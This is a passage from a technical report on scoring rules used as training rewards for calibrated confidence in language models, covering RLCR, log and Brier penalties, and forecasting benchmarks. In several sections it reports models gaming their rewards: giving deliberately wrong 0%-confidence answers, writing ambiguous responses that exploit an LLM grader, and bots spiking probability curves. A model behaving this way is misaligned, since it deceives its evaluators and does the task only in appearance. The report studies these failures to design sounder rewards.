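Subtracting a penalty from the reward for correctness might seem to force a compromise between accuracy and calibration. To see that it doesn't, suppose an answer has probability p of being right. Its expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as in the first section, so its expected reward is

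p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

Only the second term depends on the stated confidence q, and it is smallest when q = p, so honest confidence is best for any answer. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With honest confidence, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16. Deliberate nonsense at 0% confidence earns 0, less than the average reward for any answer with some chance of being right.

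RLCR gives a model little incentive to improve its answers on hard questions. Raising the chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected binary reward but only 0.0075 to the expected RLCR reward. Raising it from 90% to 95% again adds 0.05 to the binary reward, but adds 0.0925 to the RLCR reward.

### Why a log term can make wrong answers pay

The log score is also strictly proper, but adding it to correctness can reward a model for being wrong on purpose. If the model states confidence q, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 + ln 0.5 on average, or about −0.19. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. The next table shows the expected reward for an honest report under four reward functions.

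| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | Correctness minus twice Brier | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A nonsense answer earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt when the attempt's chance of being right is below about 65% with the log term, or below 50% with a doubled Brier term.

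At every stated confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. For a proper reward, the difference between the two at confidence p is the slope of the honest-report curve at p. If the difference is negative anywhere, the curve falls there, and an answer less likely to be right can have a higher expected reward. The difference is 2p for RLCR, which is never negative, and 4p − 1 for the doubled Brier term, which is negative below 25%. With the log term, a right answer at 10% confidence earns −1.30 and a wrong one earns −0.11. A larger bonus for correctness shrinks the range of confidence where right answers earn less than wrong ones, but can't eliminate it, because the log penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero.

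Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game with five options. The model saw up to five random draws and had to predict the next one, or it could enter −1 with 0% confidence. With the Brier term, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. With the log term, it entered −1 nearly every time, which gave it an accuracy of zero and a perfect Brier score. When they trained on real questions with the log term, the model did not collapse in this way, but its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% with the Brier term.

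In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did find the failure on real questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on several datasets, including DeepMath, which contains hard mathematics problems, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. In a modified HotpotQA, they removed two paragraphs at random, so the model sometimes lacked the information it needed. The table shows accuracy after training.

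| Reward | DeepMath, easier problems | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | Ordinary HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53% | 63% | 21% | 66% |
| Minus Brier | 51% | 63% | 20% | 65% |
| Minus twice Brier | 0% | 53% | 10% | 65% |
| Plus log score | 0% | 20% | 2% | 65% |

Models that gave up wrote answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On the modified HotpotQA, the relative loss was largest for hard questions, where, according to the algebra, giving up improves the reward most. It is less clear why ordinary HotpotQA was unaffected, and Tan and colleagues do not settle exactly when the failure occurs.

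A developer who prefers the log score can still use it safely by limiting it. Tan and colleagues multiplied the log term by about 0.19, which satisfies the condition for any confidence above 1 in 203, and found no sign of deliberate wrong answers. Satisfying the condition removes the incentive to be wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that training will go well. Another of their rewards, which applies an unlimited log penalty only to wrong answers, satisfies the condition at every confidence, yet accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems was only 33%.

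Dropping the correctness term is worse. Earlier sections described a hypothetical model that gets a perfect Brier score by answering everything wrongly at 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues produced such a model by taking one that binary rewards had made accurate and training its whole response on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero. When they applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and the stated confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the model's confidence was barely higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

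### The HotpotQA experiment

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one and a third with neither, so low confidence was often justified. They tested on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other datasets covering general knowledge, mathematics, science and common sense.

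The last column of the table is the average RLCR reward, which is accuracy minus the Brier score. It equals 1 minus the ECUAS loss with n = 1 from the section on stated confidence.

| Test and training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy minus Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| HotpotQA, binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
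| HotpotQA, binary reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Other datasets, before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Other datasets, binary reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Other datasets, binary reward plus classifier | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Other datasets, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

After training on right-or-wrong rewards, the model's calibration error equals its error rate on both tests, as it would if the model gave every answer 100% confidence. On HotpotQA, calibration error still fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because more answers were right. On the other datasets, accuracy barely changed and calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

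RLCR cut the calibration error to 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on the other datasets. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 0.9 points lower than with the binary reward, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 1,000 questions. A second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right, did about as well as RLCR on HotpotQA but worse on the other datasets. This approach also required running two models.

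The improvement in AUROC is relevant to Yona and colleagues' conjecture that models may lack the information needed to separate truths from errors. The binary-trained model's stated confidence separated them no better than chance, but the average probability it gave to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, so the model contained useful information that its stated confidence did not express. RLCR raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.69, close to 0.72 but still below most of the values Yona and colleagues found for realistic factual questions.

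The comparison is weakened because the two models differed in more than their reward. The binary-trained model did not state a confidence until the researchers asked for one after training, and the RLCR prompt also told the model to analyse its uncertainty. The prompt explains little of the difference in calibration. Giving it to the binary-trained model lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its error to 0.09. Tan and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because all their models stated a confidence during training and only the reward varied. The models trained only on correctness were the most overconfident, while those trained with the Brier term were well calibrated on one mathematics dataset.

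### Where accuracy fell

Damani and colleagues also trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. On three mathematics tests, accuracy was 72.9% with the binary reward and 72.7% with RLCR, while calibration error was 0.26 with the binary reward and 0.10 with RLCR. On five other datasets, accuracy was 52.5% with the binary reward and 50.9% with RLCR.

One variant lost much more accuracy. The model's comments on its own mathematics had been generic, so the team first trained it on 500 examples with better analyses, written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1, and then applied RLCR. This gave the lowest calibration errors, 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 elsewhere, but accuracy on the other datasets dropped to 43.8%. The researchers read the responses and found that the model often worked out the right answer and then entered an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt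 telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from a habit of answering with numbers, which the mathematics training had instilled. An evaluator looking only at calibration error would have preferred this variant to plain RLCR, although plain RLCR scored higher on accuracy minus the Brier score (0.23 against 0.20 for the variant before the prompt change).

These models are small by 2026 standards, and their training was short. In a repeat of the HotpotQA experiment with two other models of similar size, accuracy fell by less than a point for both. Calibration error dropped from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. When asked the same unfamiliar question repeatedly, the original RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

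### One reward for every abstention threshold

RLCR has a close link to the score in the SimpleQA section that pays 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Averaged over every t from 0 to 1, that score gives a model with confidence q

1 − (1 − q)²/2 for a right answer, and (1 − q²)/2 for a wrong one.

The RLCR rewards are 1 − (1 − q)² and −q². Adding 1 to each and dividing by 2 gives exactly these two expressions, so

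average abstention score = (1 + RLCR reward)/2.

Adding a constant to a reward or halving it doesn't change which behaviour is best. Training on RLCR therefore creates the same incentives as training on every abstention threshold at once. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, prove an equivalent result for a score that gives 1 − t for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t for an error. Adding t to each value gives the version above.

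A single threshold provides much less information about a model's confidence than a Brier term does. Damani and colleagues trained one model with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, which trains it only to distinguish whether its chance of being right is above 50%. When they later required it to answer and state its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, ten times that of RLCR, which uses a Brier term.

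A developer could also put a different threshold in each training prompt, as an open rubric does, and let the model decide whether to answer. An earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues failed because the model behaved the same whatever threshold the prompt gave. An analysis by He and colleagues traced the failure to a step in GRPO that divides rewards by their spread within each group of responses. Suppose half the responses to a question are wrong and half are abstentions. If an error loses 1 point, the algorithm converts the rewards of −1 and 0 to −1 and +1. If an error loses 9 points, it converts −9 and 0 to the same −1 and +1, so the larger penalty has no additional effect on the model.

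He et al. removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties, which otherwise made training unstable. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of its attempted answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. Kalai et al. had tested open rubrics only through prompting, so this result is evidence that training can make a model follow them more closely. Every test prompt stated a threshold, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would behave without one.

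The team compared this method with RLCR on a version of the averaged abstention score. Across all the test questions, RLCR scored higher with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 to 0.214) and lower with a 30-billion-parameter one (0.236 to 0.261). The larger RLCR model was about as accurate as the one from binary training (64.2% to 64.0%). The RLCR model in the team's detailed tests stated confidence only in multiples of 10%, so asking for 81% reliability had the same effect as asking for 89%.

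### A second confidence, for the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated the comparison between binary rewards and RLCR and found a larger loss of accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 59.5% on mathematics with the binary reward and 52.1% with RLCR. For Qwen2.5-7B, the loss was two points.

Their method has the model report its confidence q in its answer and its confidence r in the reasoning behind it. The reward is the RLCR reward minus 0.4(q − r)² if the answer is right, or minus 0.15r² if it is wrong. The first penalty discourages confidence in an answer when the model doubts its reasoning, and the second discourages confidence in reasoning that led to an error.

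| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |

RL-ARC improved calibration and recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 56.7% on mathematics with the Llama model.

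The new reward is not proper, however. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the best report is about 67% confidence in the answer and 58% in the reasoning. This happens because the first penalty pulls the two numbers together while the second pulls confidence in the reasoning down. Lee and Lee also tested the second penalty alone, which makes honest confidence in the answer best again, but the best report for the reasoning is then always zero. This version had a calibration error of 0.15 on the other datasets and an accuracy of 47.1%, practically the same as the full method. The improper part is therefore not needed for the improvement in calibration on those datasets, and it is unclear why adding a number whose best value is always zero should help.

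Lee and Lee also checked whether RL-ARC had merely made the model less confident overall. They shuffled its confidence scores among the answers, which keeps the same mix of high and low scores but breaks their link to particular questions. On mathematics, shuffling raised the calibration error only from 0.18 to 0.19, against 0.22 for RLCR, so most of the gain came from the overall mix of scores. On the other datasets, it raised the error from 0.16 to 0.19, close to RLCR's 0.20, so most of the gain depended on which answers received which scores.

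### Several answers with probabilities

A doctor unsure of a diagnosis would rather have three possibilities with probabilities than one answer marked "55%". In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers, with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average of the three Brier scores. The model still maximizes its expected reward by choosing the likeliest answers and reporting its honest confidence in each.

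Tests of the method covered medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, HotpotQA questions with one or both key paragraphs missing, and short programming tasks. The table compares ordinary RLCR with the first of the three answers.

| | Medical cases | HotpotQA | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one answer | 55% | 17% | 27% |
| Accuracy, first of three | 43% | 19% | 48% |
| Calibration error, one answer | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
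| Calibration error, first of three | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

In the medical cases, the first of the three answers was less accurate than the one-answer model's, but the three together contained more correct diagnoses than three separate attempts by that model (0.77 on average, against 0.65). They also used less than half as much text.

On HotpotQA, calibration got worse. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three only 27% of the time. The reward penalized this, and an honest model would have left most of the probability unassigned. Puri and colleagues suggest that the model's tendency to make probabilities sum to 1 was so strong that it rarely produced anything else during training. If so, the reward had few honest reports to reinforce, even though it was proper.

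### A judge that let errors escape

Gao and colleagues trained models to answer or abstain, without stating a confidence. The simplest reward for this gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, the same as the index on AA-Omniscience. Early in training, many groups of responses contained only errors and abstentions, and in those groups the algorithm always favoured abstaining, so the models learned to abstain before they learned to answer better. With small training batches, one model came to abstain on every question. All its responses then received the same reward, so it stopped learning.

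Their alternative, KARL, bases each reward on eight responses to the same question. If at least one is right, right answers receive 1, and errors and abstentions both receive −1. If none is right, abstentions receive 1 and errors receive −1. The first stage of training mixes this reward with a binary one to keep the model attempting questions.

| Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B: right / abstained / wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: right / abstained / wrong |
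|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% / 6.0% / 55.3% | 23.0% / 32.5% / 44.5% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% / 0% / 43.7% | 37.0% / 0% / 63.0% |
| Fixed reward of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% / 53.6% / 11.5% | 11.9% / 83.0% / 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% / 40.6% / 16.7% | 26.3% / 49.5% / 24.2% |

Whether the fixed reward makes models too cautious, as Gao and colleagues say, depends on the penalty for an error. KARL is better for the Llama model if the penalty is below 1.5 points, and for the Qwen model only if it is below about 0.75. KARL's reward also favours answering at much lower confidence. If the other seven responses all attempt an answer, attempting has a higher expected reward than abstaining once the chance of being right is above about 20%, compared with 50% under the fixed reward.

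The training also exposed a weakness in the grader, which was at first another language model that sorted responses into correct, incorrect and abstained. The models learned to write ambiguous responses, which the grader could count as correct if they contained the right answer and as uncertain if they didn't. Under the fixed reward, such a response earns p points on average, where p is the chance that it contains the right answer. This is in effect a binary reward, with no penalty for errors. A plain answer earns 2p − 1 on average and an abstention earns 0, so an ambiguous response scores higher than either unless p is 0 or 1.

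Gao and colleagues fixed this by first searching each response for phrases such as "I don't know" and counting any match as an abstention. The judge then decided only whether the remaining responses were right. The paper doesn't report how often the ambiguous responses had occurred. The fix also removes the credit for an honest hedge, because "probably a bibliographic database, but I don't know" now earns the same as a bare refusal. In RLCR, the model can express that doubt as a number beside its answer. The HotpotQA training checked answers by exact match, so vague wording could not earn credit there.

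## Forecasts of real events: Brier and log scores as training rewards

In a yes-or-no forecast, the evaluator defines the event and later checks whether it happened. The model submits only a probability, so it can't write an ambiguous answer or choose one it knows to be wrong. A Brier or log score can therefore be the whole reward, without the correctness term that Damani and colleagues needed for factual questions. Forecasting already uses proper scores as its usual measure, so it is a good setting for comparing them with hit rates and with each other.

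### What a hit rate at 50% hides

Suppose a forecast counts as a hit when it falls on the right side of 50%. If an event happens, forecasts of 0.51 and 0.95 are both hits, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.0025. If the event doesn't happen, both are misses, with Brier scores of 0.26 and 0.90.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, with prices on the betting market Polymarket the day before the US election. Over 16 races, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket had 0.101, counting the undecided Alaska race as a Democratic win. The two favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the eventual winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%, so their hit rates differed by one race.

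Iowa accounts for about two-fifths of the gap in Brier scores. Another third comes from Ohio and Michigan, where the superforecasters gave the winners about 85% and Polymarket gave them about 75%. Under a hit rate, these forecasts score equally because both favoured the winners. However, sixteen races on one night are weak evidence of who forecasts better, and the company was scoring its own forecasters.

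### Three scores on the same forecasts

Chi and colleagues report accuracy, Brier and log scores for each model on their WorldReasoner benchmark. Accuracy uses the 50% cutoff for yes-or-no questions. For quantities, a number is counted as correct if it is within 10% of the true value, and a range is counted as correct if it contains the true value, so an unlimited range would be correct. The Brier and log scores cover only the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which make up 82% of the benchmark.

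| Model and setting | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no search | 53.4% | 0.258 | −0.73 |
| GPT-4o, search | 59.3% | 0.273 | −1.15 |
| GPT-5.4, search | 67.3% | 0.181 | −0.54 |
| GPT-5.4, search and a graph of causes | 58.2% | 0.182 | −0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no search | 65.7% | 0.244 | −0.93 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, live web access | 88.0% | 0.115 | −1.77 |

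GPT-4o answered more questions correctly when it searched older articles, but its probabilities got worse. When GPT-5.4 also had to draw a causal graph, its accuracy fell by nine percentage points, or five of 55 questions, while its probabilities stayed about as good. Some of those five may have been questions about quantities or dates, which the other two scores leave out.

With live web access, Gemini 3 Flash could often find reports of the outcome. Its accuracy and Brier score improved greatly, but its log score, which is also proper, became almost twice as bad. If nearly all of that log loss came from the 12% of questions it got wrong, each error lost about 15 points on average, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability of less than one in a million.

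WorldReasoner simplifies the Brier and log scores for multiple-choice questions. The full Brier score needs a probability for every option and adds up the squared errors. WorldReasoner's agents instead name one option and state a confidence c, and their Brier score is (1 − c)² if the option is right and c² if it is wrong. Suppose two agents each give 40% to an option that turns out to be wrong, but one gives the right option 35% and the other gives it 5%. Both receive a simplified Brier score of 0.16, although the first forecast is much better. The simplified log score also credits both agents with the full 60% they didn't put on their chosen option.

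The simplified score can also reward an agent for naming an unlikely option. If an agent's beliefs over four options are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, naming the most likely option with 40% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.24. Naming the least likely with 10% confidence has an expected score of 0.09, and lower is better. This is a milder form of the deliberate nonsense described in earlier sections. Collecting all four probabilities would remove the incentive.

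A scoring rule gives a model the same credit whether it predicted an event or remembered it. GPT-5.4's accuracy without search fell from 69.2% to 52.7% when Chi and colleagues removed the questions that had opened before its training data ended.

### How much a confident error loses

The Brier score barely distinguishes between degrees of extreme overconfidence, while the log loss keeps growing:

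| Forecast for an event that doesn't happen | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.9 |

Both scores still reward honest forecasts at these extremes, but the log score penalises misstated probabilities much more. If a forecaster believes an event is 99% likely but states 99.9%, the expected Brier score worsens by less than 1% and the expected log loss by about 25%. The log score therefore suits forecasts of rare disasters, but a few errors can dominate its average, as they seem to have done for Gemini 3 Flash.

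The Brier score needs no limit, but developers often limit the log loss to keep training stable. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, considers a log score that treats any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome as 0.001. This makes the score improper, because a forecaster who claims certainty gets the full benefit when right but only a limited penalty when wrong. Anyone who is more than about 99.7% sure therefore does better by claiming 100%. Limiting the stated probability at both ends, to between 0.001 and 0.999, fixes this because a claim of 100% then counts as 99.9% whether it is right or wrong. Forecasts beyond the limits tie with each other, but none beats the honest one.

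Two proper scores can also rank the same two inaccurate forecasters differently. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of an event with a true probability of 0.7 and forecasts of 0.9 and 0.51. The Brier score slightly favours 0.51, while the spherical score, which divides the probability q given to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²), favours 0.9. Under either rule, each forecaster does best to report their honest belief, but neither knows the true probability, and the rules penalise their errors differently.

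### Five proper rewards for one model

A model in training also falls short of the best forecast, so the choice among proper rewards could affect what it learns. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* by training copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on five strictly proper rewards. They kept the data, number of training steps and settings the same.

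The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. One was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before March 1, 2026. The model received summaries of news articles published before a cutoff date, reasoned about them and stated a probability. The team used 7,076 questions for training and kept 965 for testing. Each model answered every test question five times.

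Three of the rewards were the log score, the negative Brier score and the spherical score. The other two were weighted averages over cutoffs, like those in the section on classifiers. One used Beta(2,8) weights, which are concentrated on low cutoffs, and the other used Beta(8,8) weights, which are concentrated near 0.5.

| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUROC | Average response, in tokens |
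|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

Here AUROC measures how well the forecasts rank events that happened above those that didn't. All five rewards improved the Brier score by a statistically significant amount. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster who always stated 28.5% would have had a Brier score of 0.204, and one who always stated 10% would have had a hit rate of 71.5%. The original model's Brier score was 0.018 better than that of the constant 28.5% forecast, and training with the Brier reward increased this lead to 0.039.

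Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each improvement into less bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), more information about which events would happen, and less noise (random variation between forecasts). Reduced bias was the largest part for every reward, though for Beta(8,8) it barely exceeded the gain in information. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original model, which suits questions where most events don't happen.

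A simple correction fitted to the original model's forecasts might have removed much of the same bias. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) call for comparing proper-score training with such a correction, using the same data, model and computing budget. Turtel and colleagues didn't make that comparison, but their results include another low-compute alternative. Taking the median of five answers from the untrained model lowered its Brier score to 0.1788, a reduction about a third as large as the one from Brier training.

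### Why the same best report led to different behaviour

Strict properness determines which report is best for a given belief, but not how strongly a reward favours one imperfect forecast over another, and the model learns from those comparisons. Turtel and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant of the GRPO algorithm from the previous section. The training signal for each forecast is its reward minus the average reward for its group of eight forecasts on the same question.

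A hypothetical group of four forecasts shows how the Brier and log rewards can diverge:

| Forecast | Event happens, Brier | Event happens, log | Event doesn't happen, Brier | Event doesn't happen, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.27 | −1.73 | +0.05 | +0.19 |
| 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.12 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| 0.20 | +0.05 | +0.58 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.40 | +0.33 | +1.27 | −0.11 | −0.30 |

When the event happens, the Brier reward most strongly encourages the forecast of 0.40, while the log reward most strongly discourages the forecast of 0.02. When the event doesn't happen, the Brier reward slightly encourages the forecast of 0.20 and the log reward slightly discourages it. Both rewards would lead to the same honest forecasts given unlimited data and a model able to represent every belief exactly, but the forecasts may still differ after 200 training steps.

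The weights on cutoffs may also explain why Beta(8,8) did worst. The rewards for forecasts of 0.02 and 0.10 differ only because of the weight on cutoffs between them. The Brier score puts 10% of its weight on cutoffs below 0.10, and Beta(2,8) puts 23% there. Beta(8,8) puts less than 0.01% there, so it barely rewarded the model for improving the low forecasts that these questions often required.

The differences between the best rewards are less certain. Each model in the main table comes from a single training run, so Turtel and colleagues trained the Brier and log versions three more times. This reversed their order, with the log-trained models getting a better average Brier score (0.1651) than the Brier-trained models (0.1662). Individual runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682. Average AUROC was identical. The log-trained models were still better calibrated, with an average calibration error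 of 0.043 against 0.066, although one of their three runs was no better than the Brier-trained ones.

One difference persisted. According to the statistical model, Brier training gave forecasts more information and log training gave them less noise. This fits the equal AUROCs, since more information and less noise both improve how forecasts rank events. It also suggests that Brier training suits a system that averages several forecasts, because averaging reduces noise. In the main experiment, taking the median of five answers did help the Brier-trained model more, lowering its Brier score by 0.0038, compared with 0.0026 for the log-trained model.

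Other features of the experiment limit how far the results apply. The team limited stated probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, which capped the log loss at 6.9. This weakened its heavy penalty for confident errors, the feature that most distinguishes it from the Brier score. The experiment covered only one base model and used the same settings for every reward, though each reward might work best with different ones. Average response length ranged from 363 to 2,692 tokens, so the models didn't use equal amounts of computing. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software produced the dataset.

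### When only first place pays

A proper score rewards honesty if forecasters want the best expected score, but in a contest they may instead want to beat everyone else's score. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters, one who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another who believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks is 20% likely. If the first instead reports more than 0.9, their expected Brier score gets worse, but they win whenever the event happens, which they think is 80% likely.

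Andrew Landgraf reasoned this way when he won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball games. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

Adding contestants or events doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) finds that dishonest reports persist in larger contests, although forecasters are approximately honest under some conditions. In the contests analysed in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026), forecasters bet on particular outcomes, so the winner is someone whose guess came true. The winner's report reveals little about the probabilities, and an observer can recover them only by combining many contestants' reports.

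Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty the only best strategy. Such a rule has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities, so some reports must tie. Their remedy is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With n forecasters and one event, forecaster i wins with probability

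1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − the average R of the others),

where R is 1 minus the Brier score. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 0.8 expects to win 50.5% of the time by reporting 0.8 and 49.4% of the time by reporting 0.95. Honesty is now best, because the only part of the formula that the forecaster can affect is a proper score.

Skill has little effect on who wins this lottery, because no contestant's chance can exceed 2/n, or 2% in a contest of 100 people. A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100%. But this version guarantees honest forecasts only if forecasters think that one event tells them nothing about the others, which is doubtful for 16 Senate races on the same night. Neither version works with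 the log score, because its penalties have no limit and a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

The same distinction applies in training. Dr. GRPO also compares each forecast with the others, but subtracting the group's average preserves the incentive for honesty, as in the lottery. Standard GRPO then divides by the spread of rewards, a step that He and colleagues removed, and this can recreate the contest's incentive to exaggerate. In a group of two with forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9 and a true probability of 0.8, the exaggerated forecast gets +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in the rest, however small the difference between the two rewards. Larger groups have the same problem when their forecasts are close together. Turtel and colleagues left out the division to preserve the scoring rule's incentives.

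### How AI forecasters compare with people

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular tournaments that compare AI systems, or bots, with ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. Metaculus scores each question by comparing the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability).

This is the difference between two log scores, multiplied by 100. The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, so luck on the shared questions doesn't help a bot get selected.

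*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros led by an average of 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 tournament. That lead is statistically indistinguishable from zero and is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a probability of 50.1% and giving it 50%. The Pros had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, equivalent to 61% against 50%, and by 1.25 points in spring 2026.

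Individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help either. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the Pros.

The spring tournament shows how the format of a forecast can affect even a proper score. Some questions about whole numbers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, at first called for a smooth curve over all values. A few bots submitted curves with a spike at each whole number, which raised their scores without better knowledge of the likely total. People had to shape their curves by clicking on a screen, so they couldn't easily do the same. Metaculus converts such questions to a whole-number format when it finds them. Its system also rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability within the expected range, so bots aren't penalized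 for their worst forecasts.

The order of the leading bots is uncertain too. In the spring, the top ten averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 on a measure that compares each bot with all the others, with 95% intervals about 8.5 points wide. Luck could therefore affect which bot finishes first, so a bot maker who cared only about first place could still have a reason to take risks.

A second benchmark supports the same conclusion, but with weaker evidence about human performance. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters who last gave predictions in 2024, so it relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. The uncertainty ranges of many of the leading systems also overlap. The organizers consider the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead, and planned to collect new superforecaster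 predictions in fall 2026.

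## Free text scored against a reference or rubric

A proper score needs a stated belief and an outcome. A forecast on Metaculus gives a probability for a defined event, but an essay, review or report may make dozens of claims with different degrees of doubt and usually gives no probability for any of them. Evaluators of free text can therefore either grade the whole text, ignoring how sure the writer was, or try to infer the writer's beliefs from the wording.

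*WildBench* (2024) collects difficult requests from real users, and GPT-4-Turbo grades each response from 1 to 10 with the help of a checklist. A 3 or 4 means a poor response that doesn't meaningfully help the user. A 5 or 6 means a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations, and a 9 or 10 means a perfect one. Kalai and colleagues point out that "I don't know" may earn only a 3 or 4, less than an answer containing errors.

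Suppose "I don't know" gets a grade of 3.5 and an answer with errors gets 5.5. A guess that cannot be fully right then scores two points more than an abstention, whereas plain accuracy would score them equally. The published score subtracts 5 from each grade and doubles the result, so the abstention gets −3 and the faulty answer gets 1. The actual gap depends on the judge, because the description of a 3 or 4 also fits an answer that is wrong throughout.

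### What a checklist awards for doubt

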